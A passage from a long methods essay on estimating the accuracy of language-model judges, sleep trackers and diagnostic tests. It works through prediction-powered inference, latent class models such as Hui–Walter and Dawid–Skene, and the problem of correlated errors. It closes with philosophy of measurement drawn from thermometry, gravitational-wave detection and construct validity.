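The proof assumes that each answer is scored as right or wrong, the verified items are a random sample, and the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time. It also assumes that the correction is unbiased and doesn't use the content of the questions. Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit for PPI when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts.

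The limit is higher when the judge is better at grading than the model is at answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each verified label could be as useful as up to four labels used without the judge. This can happen when checking is much easier than answering, or when a strong model grades a weak one. In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, a label was as useful as more than two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one, apart from one slight exception with probability scores.

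A more accurate judge doesn't guarantee a large reduction in the number of verified labels needed, either. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the solar-cell answers without an answer key, and 85% of its verdicts were right. Only 20% of the answers were correct. At the judge's error rates, each verified label is still worth only about 1.45 labels used without the judge.

### Correcting a device's readings

The same choice between methods arises with continuous readings such as minutes of sleep. PPI applies directly, by averaging the device's readings over all nights and subtracting the device's average error on a random sample of nights with PSG.

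When sleep is an input to another analysis, such as the effect of sleep on memory, the usual method is *regression calibration*. On the verified nights, the researcher fits a line that predicts the PSG value from the band's reading. The predictions then replace the readings on all the other nights. Suppose the band averages 440 minutes and PSG averages 420, and the line has a slope of 0.8:

predicted sleep = 420 + 0.8 × (reading − 440)

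A reading of 500 becomes 468. This correction removes the band's 20-minute bias and pulls extreme readings towards the average. It also corrects the flattened slope in the earlier memory example, raising it from 8 points per hour to 10 (8 / 0.8). The method assumes that the band's errors are related to memory only through sleep itself.

The line depends on how much sleep varies among the people in the verified sample. A slope of 0.8 is right if true sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes and the band's error has a standard deviation of 30 minutes. In a group whose true sleep has a standard deviation of only 30 minutes, the right slope is 0.5, and using 0.8 would give 6.25 points per hour. Regression calibration therefore has the same weakness as PPI when the verified sample comes from a different population.

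The alternative is to fit the line the other way, predicting the reading from the truth, and then invert it, as the Rogan–Gladen estimator does. That line can still hold in a new group, but inverting it magnifies noise. For the Verily watch, each extra minute of true deep sleep adds only about 0.23 minutes to the fitted reading, so inverting the line would turn a random 10-minute error in the reading into a 43-minute error in the estimate.

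A straight line isn't always suitable. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gave ratings from 1 to 3, where true quality rose unevenly from one rating to the next. All the correction methods gave valid intervals. The narrowest came from methods that estimated the average quality at each rating or fitted a curve.

### Checking only the disagreements

Checking only the items on which two instruments disagree saves expert time, but it misses errors that both instruments share. Suppose a judge and an old answer key agree on 900 of 1,000 answers. Experts check the other 100 and side with the judge on 60 and with the key on 40. If the developer assumes that both were right whenever they agreed, the judge appears to be 96% accurate and the key 94%.

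But suppose both were wrong on 90 of the 900. The judge is then right on 810 + 60 answers, or 87%, and the key on 85%. The experts never saw the shared errors, so the method overstates both accuracies. It still correctly measures the judge's two-point lead, because answers that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference.

Treating the disagreements as a random sample is also wrong, in the other direction, because the judge was right on only 60% of them.

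The remedy is to check some of the agreements as well. If experts check a random 100 of the 900, they will find about 10 shared errors. Each checked agreement represents nine, so the estimate is about 90 shared errors. Experts can still focus on disagreements, as long as every item has a known chance of selection and the analyst weights it accordingly. Similarly, a developer who checks only the answers a judge has flagged can learn how many flags are mistaken, but needs to check some unflagged answers to estimate how many bad ones the judge missed.

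### When the verified labels are wrong

These corrections treat the verified labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that human raters agree or have settled their differences beforehand. If the raters make mistakes, PPI estimates the share of answers that the raters would call right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the raters have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. They will call 52.5% of the answers right, and more verified labels will only narrow the interval around that figure.

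Reusing such labels for another model can do more damage. Suppose the experts' mistakes are unrelated to those of the judge in the hand-worked example. The judge's sensitivity measured against the experts then appears to be 0.84 instead of 0.90, and its specificity 0.67 instead of 0.70. If the judge passes 78% of a new model's answers, Rogan–Gladen estimates the model's accuracy at 88%. The true accuracy is 80%, and the experts would have marked 78% of the answers right. The correction is too large because it counts some of the experts' mistakes as the judge's.

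When the experts and the judge accept the same persuasive wrong answers, the judge's specificity looks better than it is, and the corrected score stays too high. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) notes that human labels are commonly assumed to be error-free, and offers a method that instead uses several fallible labels for each item. This method requires assumptions about how the labellers' errors are related, and the labels alone can't fully test those assumptions.

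## Estimating accuracy with no verified sample

Some projects have no verified labels but have several imperfect instruments that have labelled the same items. Instruments that are usually right will usually agree, so the pattern of their agreement can be used to estimate how accurate each one is. Medical statisticians use *latent class models* to estimate the error rates of tests this way when no test detects an infection perfectly. Each item's true class is latent, or hidden, and the model estimates it along with the error rates.

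### Counting equations and unknowns

A single judge's pass rate gives one equation, the measured-score formula, with three unknowns: the true share of right answers, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. Each additional judge adds two unknowns. Two judges can produce four patterns of verdicts on an answer, and because the shares of those patterns must add up to 100%, they give three independent equations for five unknowns. Three judges can produce eight patterns, which give seven equations for seven unknowns.

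| Design | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two instruments, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two instruments, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three instruments, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four instruments, one population | 15 | 9 |

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) uses this count to explain why two designs are popular. One applies three tests to one population. The other, which Hui and Walter proposed in 1980, applies two tests to two populations with different disease prevalence.

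### Two judges and two sets of answers

The Hui–Walter design also works for judges. Suppose judges A and B grade two sets of 1,000 answers, and nobody knows how many answers are right in either set. (The counts are invented.)

| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 582 | 198 | 78 | 142 |
| Set 2 | 306 | 234 | 74 | 386 |

Judge A's pass rate falls from 78% in set 1 to 54% in set 2, and judge B's falls from 66% to 38%. If each judge has the same error rates in both sets, the drop in its pass rate equals its J times the drop in true accuracy.

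The judges also pass the same answers more often than chance would produce. In set 1, chance alone would give 0.78 × 0.66, or 51.5%, but they both pass 58.2%. If their errors are independent, this excess is

excess = p(1 − p) × J of A × J of B

where *p* is the set's true accuracy. The excess is 0.0672 in set 1 and 0.1008 in set 2. Dividing each by the product of the two drops (0.24 × 0.28 = 0.0672) cancels the Js and leaves two equations:

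p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 1

p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 1.5

In one solution, 80% of the answers in set 1 and 40% of those in set 2 are right. The drops in pass rate from set 1 to set 2 then give a J of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. From the pass rates themselves, A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and B has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

The equations have one other solution, in which 20% and 60% of the answers are right and both judges are usually wrong. Such mirror images fit the data equally well, as *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* explains, and analysts choose the more plausible one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies a latent class model to language-model judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. This choice is sensible unless most judges are usually wrong.

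*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the design's assumptions: the populations differ in prevalence, the tests have the same error rates in both, and their errors are independent given the true status. If the two sets had the same true accuracy, neither pass rate would drop from one to the other, and the equations would have no unique solution. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly even when the prevalences are merely similar.

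It can also need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle would need 50,000 samples to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 points. Estimating the accuracy of judges should take fewer samples, because right and wrong answers are usually both common.

Assuming equal error rates is risky if the two sets come from different models, because real judges are sometimes more lenient towards one model than another. Suppose B accepts 10% of wrong answers in set 1 but 30% in set 2. The method then estimates accuracies of 70% and 35%, when the true figures are still 80% and 40%. The six equations still have an exact solution with plausible error rates, so the counts don't reveal the mistake.

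### Three judges and one set of answers

With three judges, one set of answers is enough. Suppose that half the answers are right, that the judges are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate on right and wrong answers alike, and that their errors are independent. Code a pass as +1 and a fail as −1, then multiply two judges' votes on each answer. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, and its average is

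average product = (2 × one judge's accuracy − 1) × (2 × the other's accuracy − 1)

| Pair | Agreement | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Judges 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Judges 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

An analyst who has only the votes can work backwards from the three products. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels the other judges:

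(2 × accuracy of judge 1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation returns exactly 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. (The negative square roots give the mirror image, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.)

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that handles any number of judges and categories:

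1. Guess each item's true label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Calculate how common each label is and how often each judge gives each verdict to items with that label. For right-or-wrong verdicts, these rates are the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item. To do this, multiply the label's overall share by each judge's probability of giving the verdict it gave, then rescale so that the item's probabilities add up to 1.
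4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, so that an item with a 70% chance of being right counts as 0.7 of a right answer. Stop when the estimates barely change.

Suppose judge 1 passes an answer and judges 2 and 3 fail it. At the accuracies above, step 3 gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.027 for "right" and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.028 for "wrong". Judge 1's vote almost balances the other two, so the answer has a 49% chance of being right. This multiplication is valid only if the judges' errors are independent.

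The algorithm will produce an answer even when the votes don't contain enough information to determine one. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine labels from two language models. With two judges and one population, there are more unknowns than equations, however many categories there are. The missing information must have come from elsewhere, and the study supplied some by starting the algorithm from 400 human labels and building in the assumption that each model is usually right.

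### When two judges share errors

Now suppose that judges 2 and 3 come from the same company and are both wrong on 15% of answers, instead of the 6% that independent errors would produce. Neither has become more or less accurate, but they now agree on 80% of answers, and their average product rises from 0.24 to 0.60. The formula gives very different results:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
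|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 75% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 97% |
| Judge 3 | 70% | 82% |

The formula treats the extra agreement between judges 2 and 3 as a sign of accuracy, so judge 1, which doesn't share their mistakes, appears to be the worst. If these estimates are used in step 3 of the algorithm, judge 2's vote outweighs the other two combined, and only 80% of the combined verdicts are right. A simple majority vote would be right 83% of the time, and judge 1 alone 90%. The model's estimate of its own accuracy would be 97%.

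Vacek showed in 1985 that ignoring shared errors biases the estimated error rates. Torrance's 1994 thesis, *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found the pattern in the table, in which two observers with related errors look more accurate than they are and a third looks less accurate. If all the tests tend to err together, they all look too accurate, according to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the exact formulas for three tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

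*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* mentions two reasons medical tests share errors. Some tests measure the same substance, and every test is likely to miss mild cases. Judges would similarly tend to miss the same subtly wrong answers, even if they had nothing else in common.

Some researchers think the danger of related errors is overstated. In simulations, *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found little bias when a third factor, such as severity, had a moderate effect on both tests. The p53 study found no convincing evidence of related errors among laboratory methods for reading a gene. These results are reassuring about tests that work in different ways, but language-model judges make the same mistakes far more often than independent judges would.

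Repeated verdicts from one judge share its systematic errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) offers a latent class model that allows the verdicts to be correlated. The model requires a positive J, and how well it recovers the true labels depends on the size of J. It still can't detect a wrong answer that the judge accepts every time.

### Tests on language-model judges

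*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared the Dawid–Skene algorithm with majority voting on its panel of nine language models, using four datasets. Three test reasoning about short texts, with the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the reference, and the fourth is RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge |
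|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

The algorithm's largest gain over majority voting was 0.8 points, and it did worse on MNLI. Better estimates of each judge's accuracy wouldn't have helped much, because weighting the votes by accuracies calculated from the reference labels gained at most 0.2 points. The best single judge won on three datasets, but nobody could have identified it without verified labels.

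On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous items, since the study deliberately included many on which people disagreed. Still, a method that measures uncertainty by disagreement among the judges would treat all 319 unanimous verdicts as certain.

Modelling the shared errors works better. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges that represents how strongly their votes move together, and allow it to differ between positive and negative items. With six judges, this model has 43 unknowns and 63 equations. They fitted it without using the true labels and then checked it against them:

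| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Model with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a news summary | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains are large, but the main comparison omits the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether the six votes together worked better than one well-chosen judge.

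Balasubramanian and colleagues also construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, yet a method that assumes the judges' errors are independent keeps making mistakes no matter how many judges vote. Nearly all the judges vote the same way on positive items, usually correctly but sometimes wrongly, while their votes on negative items are more evenly split. A method that models this pattern can identify a positive item from a lopsided vote, even when the majority is wrong. The case is artificial, but it shows that shared errors can help reveal the true label as well as hide it.

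### Assuming only limits on error rates

An analyst who doesn't trust the assumption that judges' errors are independent can drop it. But if errors can be related in any way, the votes of any panel are compatible with any true share of positive items from 0% to 100%, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. All the judges might be responding to something irrelevant. Assuming that positive items get at least as many positive votes as negative items doesn't narrow the range either, because judges whose votes are unrelated to the truth can also satisfy that assumption.

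Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity do narrow it. Suppose a judge labels a share *w* of items positive, its sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity is at least *b*. It labels at least *a* of the truly positive items positive, so the true share can't exceed *w*/*a*. The same reasoning for the negative items gives the lower limit:

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ true share ≤ w / a

Chen and colleagues apply this to 1,000 chatbot responses, of which human experts had judged 65.0% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. If those rates are taken as minimums, the true share must be between 49.7% and 70.7%. Lowering the minimums to 0.755 and 0.823 to allow for sampling error widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

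Two weaker judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, didn't narrow the range at all. But it matters which judge cast each vote, because with only the number of flags per response, the narrowest range an analyst could have given was 34.8% to 73.1%.

The researchers also checked whether unanimous verdicts can be trusted. The three judges were unanimously wrong about 14.2% of the toxic responses, which none of them flagged, and 4.3% of the harmless ones, which all of them flagged.

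In practice, the limits on a judge's error rates usually come from verified labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine such limits with a small human-labelled sample in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (later retitled *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*). Their method finds the failure rate and judge error rates that best explain both the human labels and the judge's verdicts, considering only error rates within the limits.

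The original proposal took the limits from related tasks or past evaluations, but the later version takes them from the human-labelled sample itself. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the later version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods such as PPI++, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Estimating error rates separately for different groups of items raised the reduction to about 23% on the comments and more than 30% on the chatbot responses when labels were scarce.

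Wrong limits on the judge's error rates bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues prove, for the simplest case of fixed error rates, that this bias remains however much data the analyst collects. When failures are rare, the limit on how often the judge flags good answers matters most. In their simulations, tight limits around the wrong values could do worse than PPI++, while somewhat looser ones usually still helped.

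### Which assumptions the votes can refute

| Assumption | Where it is needed | Can the votes refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most instruments are better than chance | Every latent class model | No, because the mirror image fits equally well |
| Errors are independent | Hui–Walter, Dawid–Skene and the three-judge formula | Sometimes, if there are more equations than unknowns |
| Error rates are the same in every population | Hui–Walter | Sometimes, with a third instrument or population |
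| Error rates stay within stated limits | Bounds | Yes, if no true share satisfies all the limits |

The assumption in the last row, that a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay above set limits, is the easiest to check. Suppose two judges grade the same answers, and a developer believes that both have a sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.9. One judge passes 60% of the answers, which implies that between 56% and 67% should pass. The other passes 40%, which implies 33% to 44%. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the limits is wrong. Overlapping ranges wouldn't show that the limits were right.

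Independence is harder to check, because with three judges and one population the equations usually have an exact solution whether or not the errors are independent. Adding a fourth judge gives more equations than unknowns, which makes a test possible. Suppose judge 4 is 75% accurate and errs independently, while judges 2 and 3 still share errors. Split the four judges into two pairs, average the product of the two votes within each pair, and multiply the two averages. If all four judges erred independently, every split would give the same number. Here the split that pairs judges 2 and 3 gives 0.24 and the other two give 0.096, so the errors are not all independent.

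They don't reveal which judges share errors, however. Two explanations fit:

| | Judges 2 and 3 share errors | Judges 1 and 4 share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of judge 1 | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy of judge 2 | 80% | 97% |
| Accuracy of judge 3 | 70% | 82% |
| Accuracy of judge 4 | 75% | 66% |

Both predict exactly the same frequency for each of the 16 vote patterns, so collecting more votes could never distinguish them, even though they differ on which judge is best.

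Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that estimates of medical test accuracy depend on how the analyst assumes the tests' errors are related, yet the data can rarely distinguish one assumption from another. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) notes that models with related errors need at least four tests to have a unique solution without outside information. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that even ten diagnostic tests may not be enough to identify the right model. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, report that standard goodness-of-fit tests also have trouble detecting violations of the assumption that errors are independent.

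A few verified labels can resolve the ambiguity. In follow-up work summarized by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that the estimates hardly depended on the assumed relation between errors once a small percentage of cases had a reference result. In the four-judge example, an expert could check ten answers on which judges 1 and 2 disagree. Judge 1 should be right on about seven if judges 2 and 3 share errors, but on only about one if judges 1 and 4 share errors.

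## Whether an instrument can be verified without a better one

The experts who check a judge's answers can be wrong too. A better expert could check their work, but that expert could also be wrong. Scientists faced this problem long before machine learning, and philosophers have studied how they dealt with it.

### The regress argument

1. To verify an instrument, someone has to compare it with a verified reference.
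2. Verifying that reference takes another verified reference, and so on.
3. The supply of references runs out, so the chain either ends at one that nobody has checked or loops back to an instrument already in it.
4. An instrument whose chain ends or loops in this way isn't verified, so no instrument ever is.

Researchers check a watch's sleep measurements against a technician's scoring of polysomnography, and they can check the technician only against other technicians, who often disagree.

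Verification in JCGM's sense requires only objective evidence, which can be strong without being conclusive. The conclusion is easy to accept if "verified" means "beyond doubt", but under JCGM's definition the argument is a serious problem only if all such evidence has to come from a better instrument, as step 1 assumes. Thermometry is a good test of that assumption because its pioneers began without a trusted thermometer.

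### How to calibrate the first thermometers

The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructs this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and the lecture notes in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduce many of its figures. Early makers marked the liquid's level in melting ice and in boiling water, then divided the space between the marks evenly. Thermometers made this way agree at both marks but not between them:

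| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids expands evenly with temperature. To find out which one, if any, an investigator would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. Hasok Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*.

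Even the two marks needed justifying. Earlier proposals for a fixed point included melting butter, the greatest summer heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Boiling water was a poor choice too. After Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, the water didn't boil until 112°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100.0°C in a metal one. The temperature of the steam above the water was much steadier, so Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam instead.

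Investigators could discover most of this without a liquid that expands evenly. To check whether steam always has the same temperature, they only needed to see whether the liquid returned to the same level. A device that shows only whether one thing is hotter than another is a *thermoscope*. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly matched the sensation of hot and cold, which nobody had verified. Step 3 of the argument is therefore correct about thermometry, where the chain does end in something unverified.

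Step 4 is the weaker one, because a poor starting point doesn't have to limit the accuracy of what people build on it. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading for the lukewarm water, and people accept that reading over what their hands feel. They came to trust the thermoscope because it agreed with sensation in most cases, then used it to correct sensation in the rest.

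### De Luc's mixtures and Regnault's test

De Luc tried to find the right liquid for a thermometer by making water of a known temperature. He reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points must be exactly halfway between them, which is 40 on his scale of 80 degrees. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury.

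De Luc assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that mixtures of hot and cold water are hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they are cooler. Settling the matter would have required a thermometer that was already trusted.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers using almost no theory. He required all thermometers of one type to agree with each other, which he called *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made of another read 354.0°C, although both had read exactly 100°C at the boiling point of water. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C.

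Regnault's test shows that step 1 is false when it comes to detecting errors. He found errors of several degrees in mercury thermometers without a better instrument, because two different readings of one temperature can't both be right. Passing the test is weaker evidence that an instrument is accurate. Air and another gas differed by almost 3°C at about 320°C, and if the thermometers of each gas had agreed with one another, the test could not have shown which gas to trust. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault had no final proof, since he could always have varied something else, and he had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

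Developers apply a version of Regnault's test when they swap the order of two answers or reword a judge's instructions to see whether the verdict changes. This is more demanding than repeating the same measurement because they vary something that shouldn't matter. But instruments can pass the test while sharing the same error, as a thousand watches running one sleep-tracking algorithm would if they all labeled quiet wakefulness as sleep.

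### Coherence or truth

Hasok Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. At each stage, researchers start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then correct the first. NYU's notes on the book list the stages for temperature: sensation, thermoscopes, numerical thermometers that used boiling water, and ones that used steam.

Philosophers disagree about what makes the later stages better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that for Chang and Bas van Fraassen, a measurement practice succeeds by making theory and instruments fit together more closely. On this view, nobody can compare the results with the true temperature independently of the practice.

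*Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) replies that some agreement is hard to explain unless the instruments have found something real. In the early twentieth century, physicists estimated the number of particles in a mole from the jitter of particles in a liquid, the charge on oil drops, the radiation from hot objects and the blue of the sky. These methods gave similar values even though they relied on different theories and jitter was the evidence in one experiment but a source of noise in another.

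We find Isaac's reply more useful for judges and devices, because coherence is too easy to produce. Training two judges on each other's verdicts would make them more coherent but not necessarily more accurate. Agreement is strong evidence when the methods could easily have disagreed. However, Isaac's argument covers only numerical measurements, not classification. Two yes-or-no judges often agree by chance, while two unrelated methods rarely match to three digits that way.

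Timekeeping shows how far mutual correction can go. Isaac describes Coordinated Universal Time as a weighted average of many atomic clocks that gives more weight to clocks that have stayed close to earlier averages. The Dawid–Skene algorithm weights judges in much the same way, and it fails when the judges share errors. As an extra safeguard, timekeepers calibrate the everyday atomic clocks against more elaborate ones based on the caesium transition that defines the second.

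### Harry Collins and the gravitational-wave detectors

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that a large aluminium bar had detected about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day. Six other groups built detectors and found none. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the scientists, argued that these failures couldn't settle the question by themselves, for a reason Feiten sets out in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, but to know whether a detector is good, they need to see whether it gives the right result, which is what they are trying to find out.

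Collins called this the *experimenters' regress*. It adds to the first regress the problem that building a detector takes skill nobody can fully write down. A failed replication may therefore mean that the effect isn't real or that the second team did the experiment badly. Collins also found that scientists justified their opinions of each other's work by citing reputation, personality, university and even nationality, and concluded that no scientific criteria could decide the matter. Feiten rightly objects that their use of such reasons doesn't prove that better ones were unavailable.

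Allan Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) that there were better grounds for judging Weber's results. Weber's critics exchanged data and software. They fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them, but Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. They also tried Weber's method on their own data and still saw no waves. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced false matches between two detectors. He had also reported matches between recordings that turned out to be four hours apart.

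Collins answers that Weber could have rejected the calibration, because an electrical pulse at one end of a bar may not act like a gravitational wave passing through all of it. He doesn't claim the critics were irrational. Franklin says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave case isn't typical of experiments in physics.

Collins is right that a determined defender can always find a way to reject the evidence against a claim, but doing so makes the claim less plausible. To keep believing in the waves Weber reported, a physicist had to suppose that they were unlike the test pulses and that six groups had missed them, and had to overlook the mistakes in Weber's analysis. The evidence against Weber was strong even though no single part of it was conclusive.

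Physicists first detected gravitational waves in September 2015, using far more sensitive equipment than before. Before then, the field's leaders had twice secretly inserted fake signals to test their analysts. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, says that now that the waves have been established, scientists can judge a detector by whether it finds them.

### Tests with known answers

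The calibration pulses and fake signals show another way to avoid step 1. An experimenter who makes the thing to be measured knows its value without measuring it. Sleep researchers could ask volunteers to lie still and press a button every minute for half an hour, then count how many of those minutes a watch labels "asleep". Developers can plant an error in a correct answer and check whether a judge detects it. RAND's software tests judges this way.

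In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang and colleagues had three judges from different companies grade investment rationales on a five-point scale. The judges' average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.72, well above the 0.4 minimum the researchers had set in advance for publishing a ranking. To test the judges, the researchers had also prepared 50 rationales that were correct but very short. The judges scored these 2.81 points below the ordinary ones, revealing a shared preference for longer text that their high agreement had concealed.

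Collins's objection applies to these tests too. A planted error may be cruder than the errors a model makes naturally, and a volunteer pressing a button isn't quite like an insomniac at 3 a.m. Chang and colleagues' result also depends on whether a short rationale that omits detail deserves full marks. Tests with known answers are therefore better at showing that an instrument is bad than at estimating how accurate a good one is in ordinary use.

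Without such a test, a finding that nothing is wrong is hard to interpret. If a safety evaluation finds no dangerous behaviour in a model, the model may be safe, or the evaluation may not be sensitive enough to detect the danger.

### Construct validity

Psychologists often have neither a reference nor a way to produce a known amount of what they measure, such as anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed *construct validity* for these cases. A *construct* is a theoretical quantity that nobody can observe directly. The researcher states how the construct should relate to other things, then checks whether the test scores relate to them in the same way. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should rise before an exam and fall after treatment. If they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong.

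*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this to benchmarks. Two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other more strongly than either does with a history quiz. If all benchmarks correlate equally with each other, there is little reason to think the mathematics ones measure mathematics in particular.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a table, the *multitrait–multimethod matrix*. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every set of scores with every other. In this invented example, a language-model judge and a group of experts score the same answers for accuracy and clarity. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each set of scores with a repeat of the same measurement.

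| | Judge: accuracy | Judge: clarity | Experts: accuracy | Experts: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: accuracy | (0.95) | | | |
| Judge: clarity | 0.80 | (0.94) | | |
| Experts: accuracy | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Experts: clarity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.80) |

*Convergent validity* means that different methods agree about the same trait. The judge's accuracy scores correlate at 0.45 with the experts' accuracy scores, which looks like modest support for the judge. *Discriminant validity* means that scores for different traits stay distinct. The judge fails this test because its accuracy scores correlate more strongly with the experts' clarity scores (0.50) and with its own clarity scores (0.80) than with the experts' accuracy scores. It is probably giving high accuracy scores to answers that are easy to read, a problem that the 0.45 correlation alone would not reveal.

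This works even if the experts' scores are not entirely accurate, so a researcher could replace the experts with a second imperfect method and read the table in the same way. For example, someone could measure total sleep and deep sleep with both a watch and a headband. If the watch's deep-sleep figure followed its own total-sleep figure more closely than it followed the headband's deep-sleep figure, the wearer would learn little about deep sleep from it.

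In practice, instruments pass the convergent test much more easily than the discriminant ones. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) measured six personality traits in simulated users by three methods, one using a language-model judge. Of 360 comparisons on one dataset, 99% showed a correlation significantly above zero between different methods' scores for the same trait, but only 68% also passed both discriminant tests. On two other datasets, the weakest traits were creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which may overlap in real people too, so some of the failures may not be due to flaws in the instruments. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the same tests to 56 AI benchmarks by comparing how each pair of benchmarks ranks models.

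Checking an instrument by its agreement with other methods works only if the methods are truly different. Two language models with similar training are closer to one method than to two, and their shared errors would count as convergent validity. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, all 14 judges recognized about 58% of the valid comments but only 2% of the invalid ones. According to *Measurement in Science*, the philosopher Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard than correlation, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Tests with known answers come closer to this standard because the experimenter changes the attribute and checks whether the score changes too.

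### When experts disagree

Regnault's test assumes that a thing has only one temperature at a time. That assumption is safe for temperature, but an answer may not have exactly one correct rating for "helpful" or "toxic". If it has several, two judges can disagree without either being wrong.

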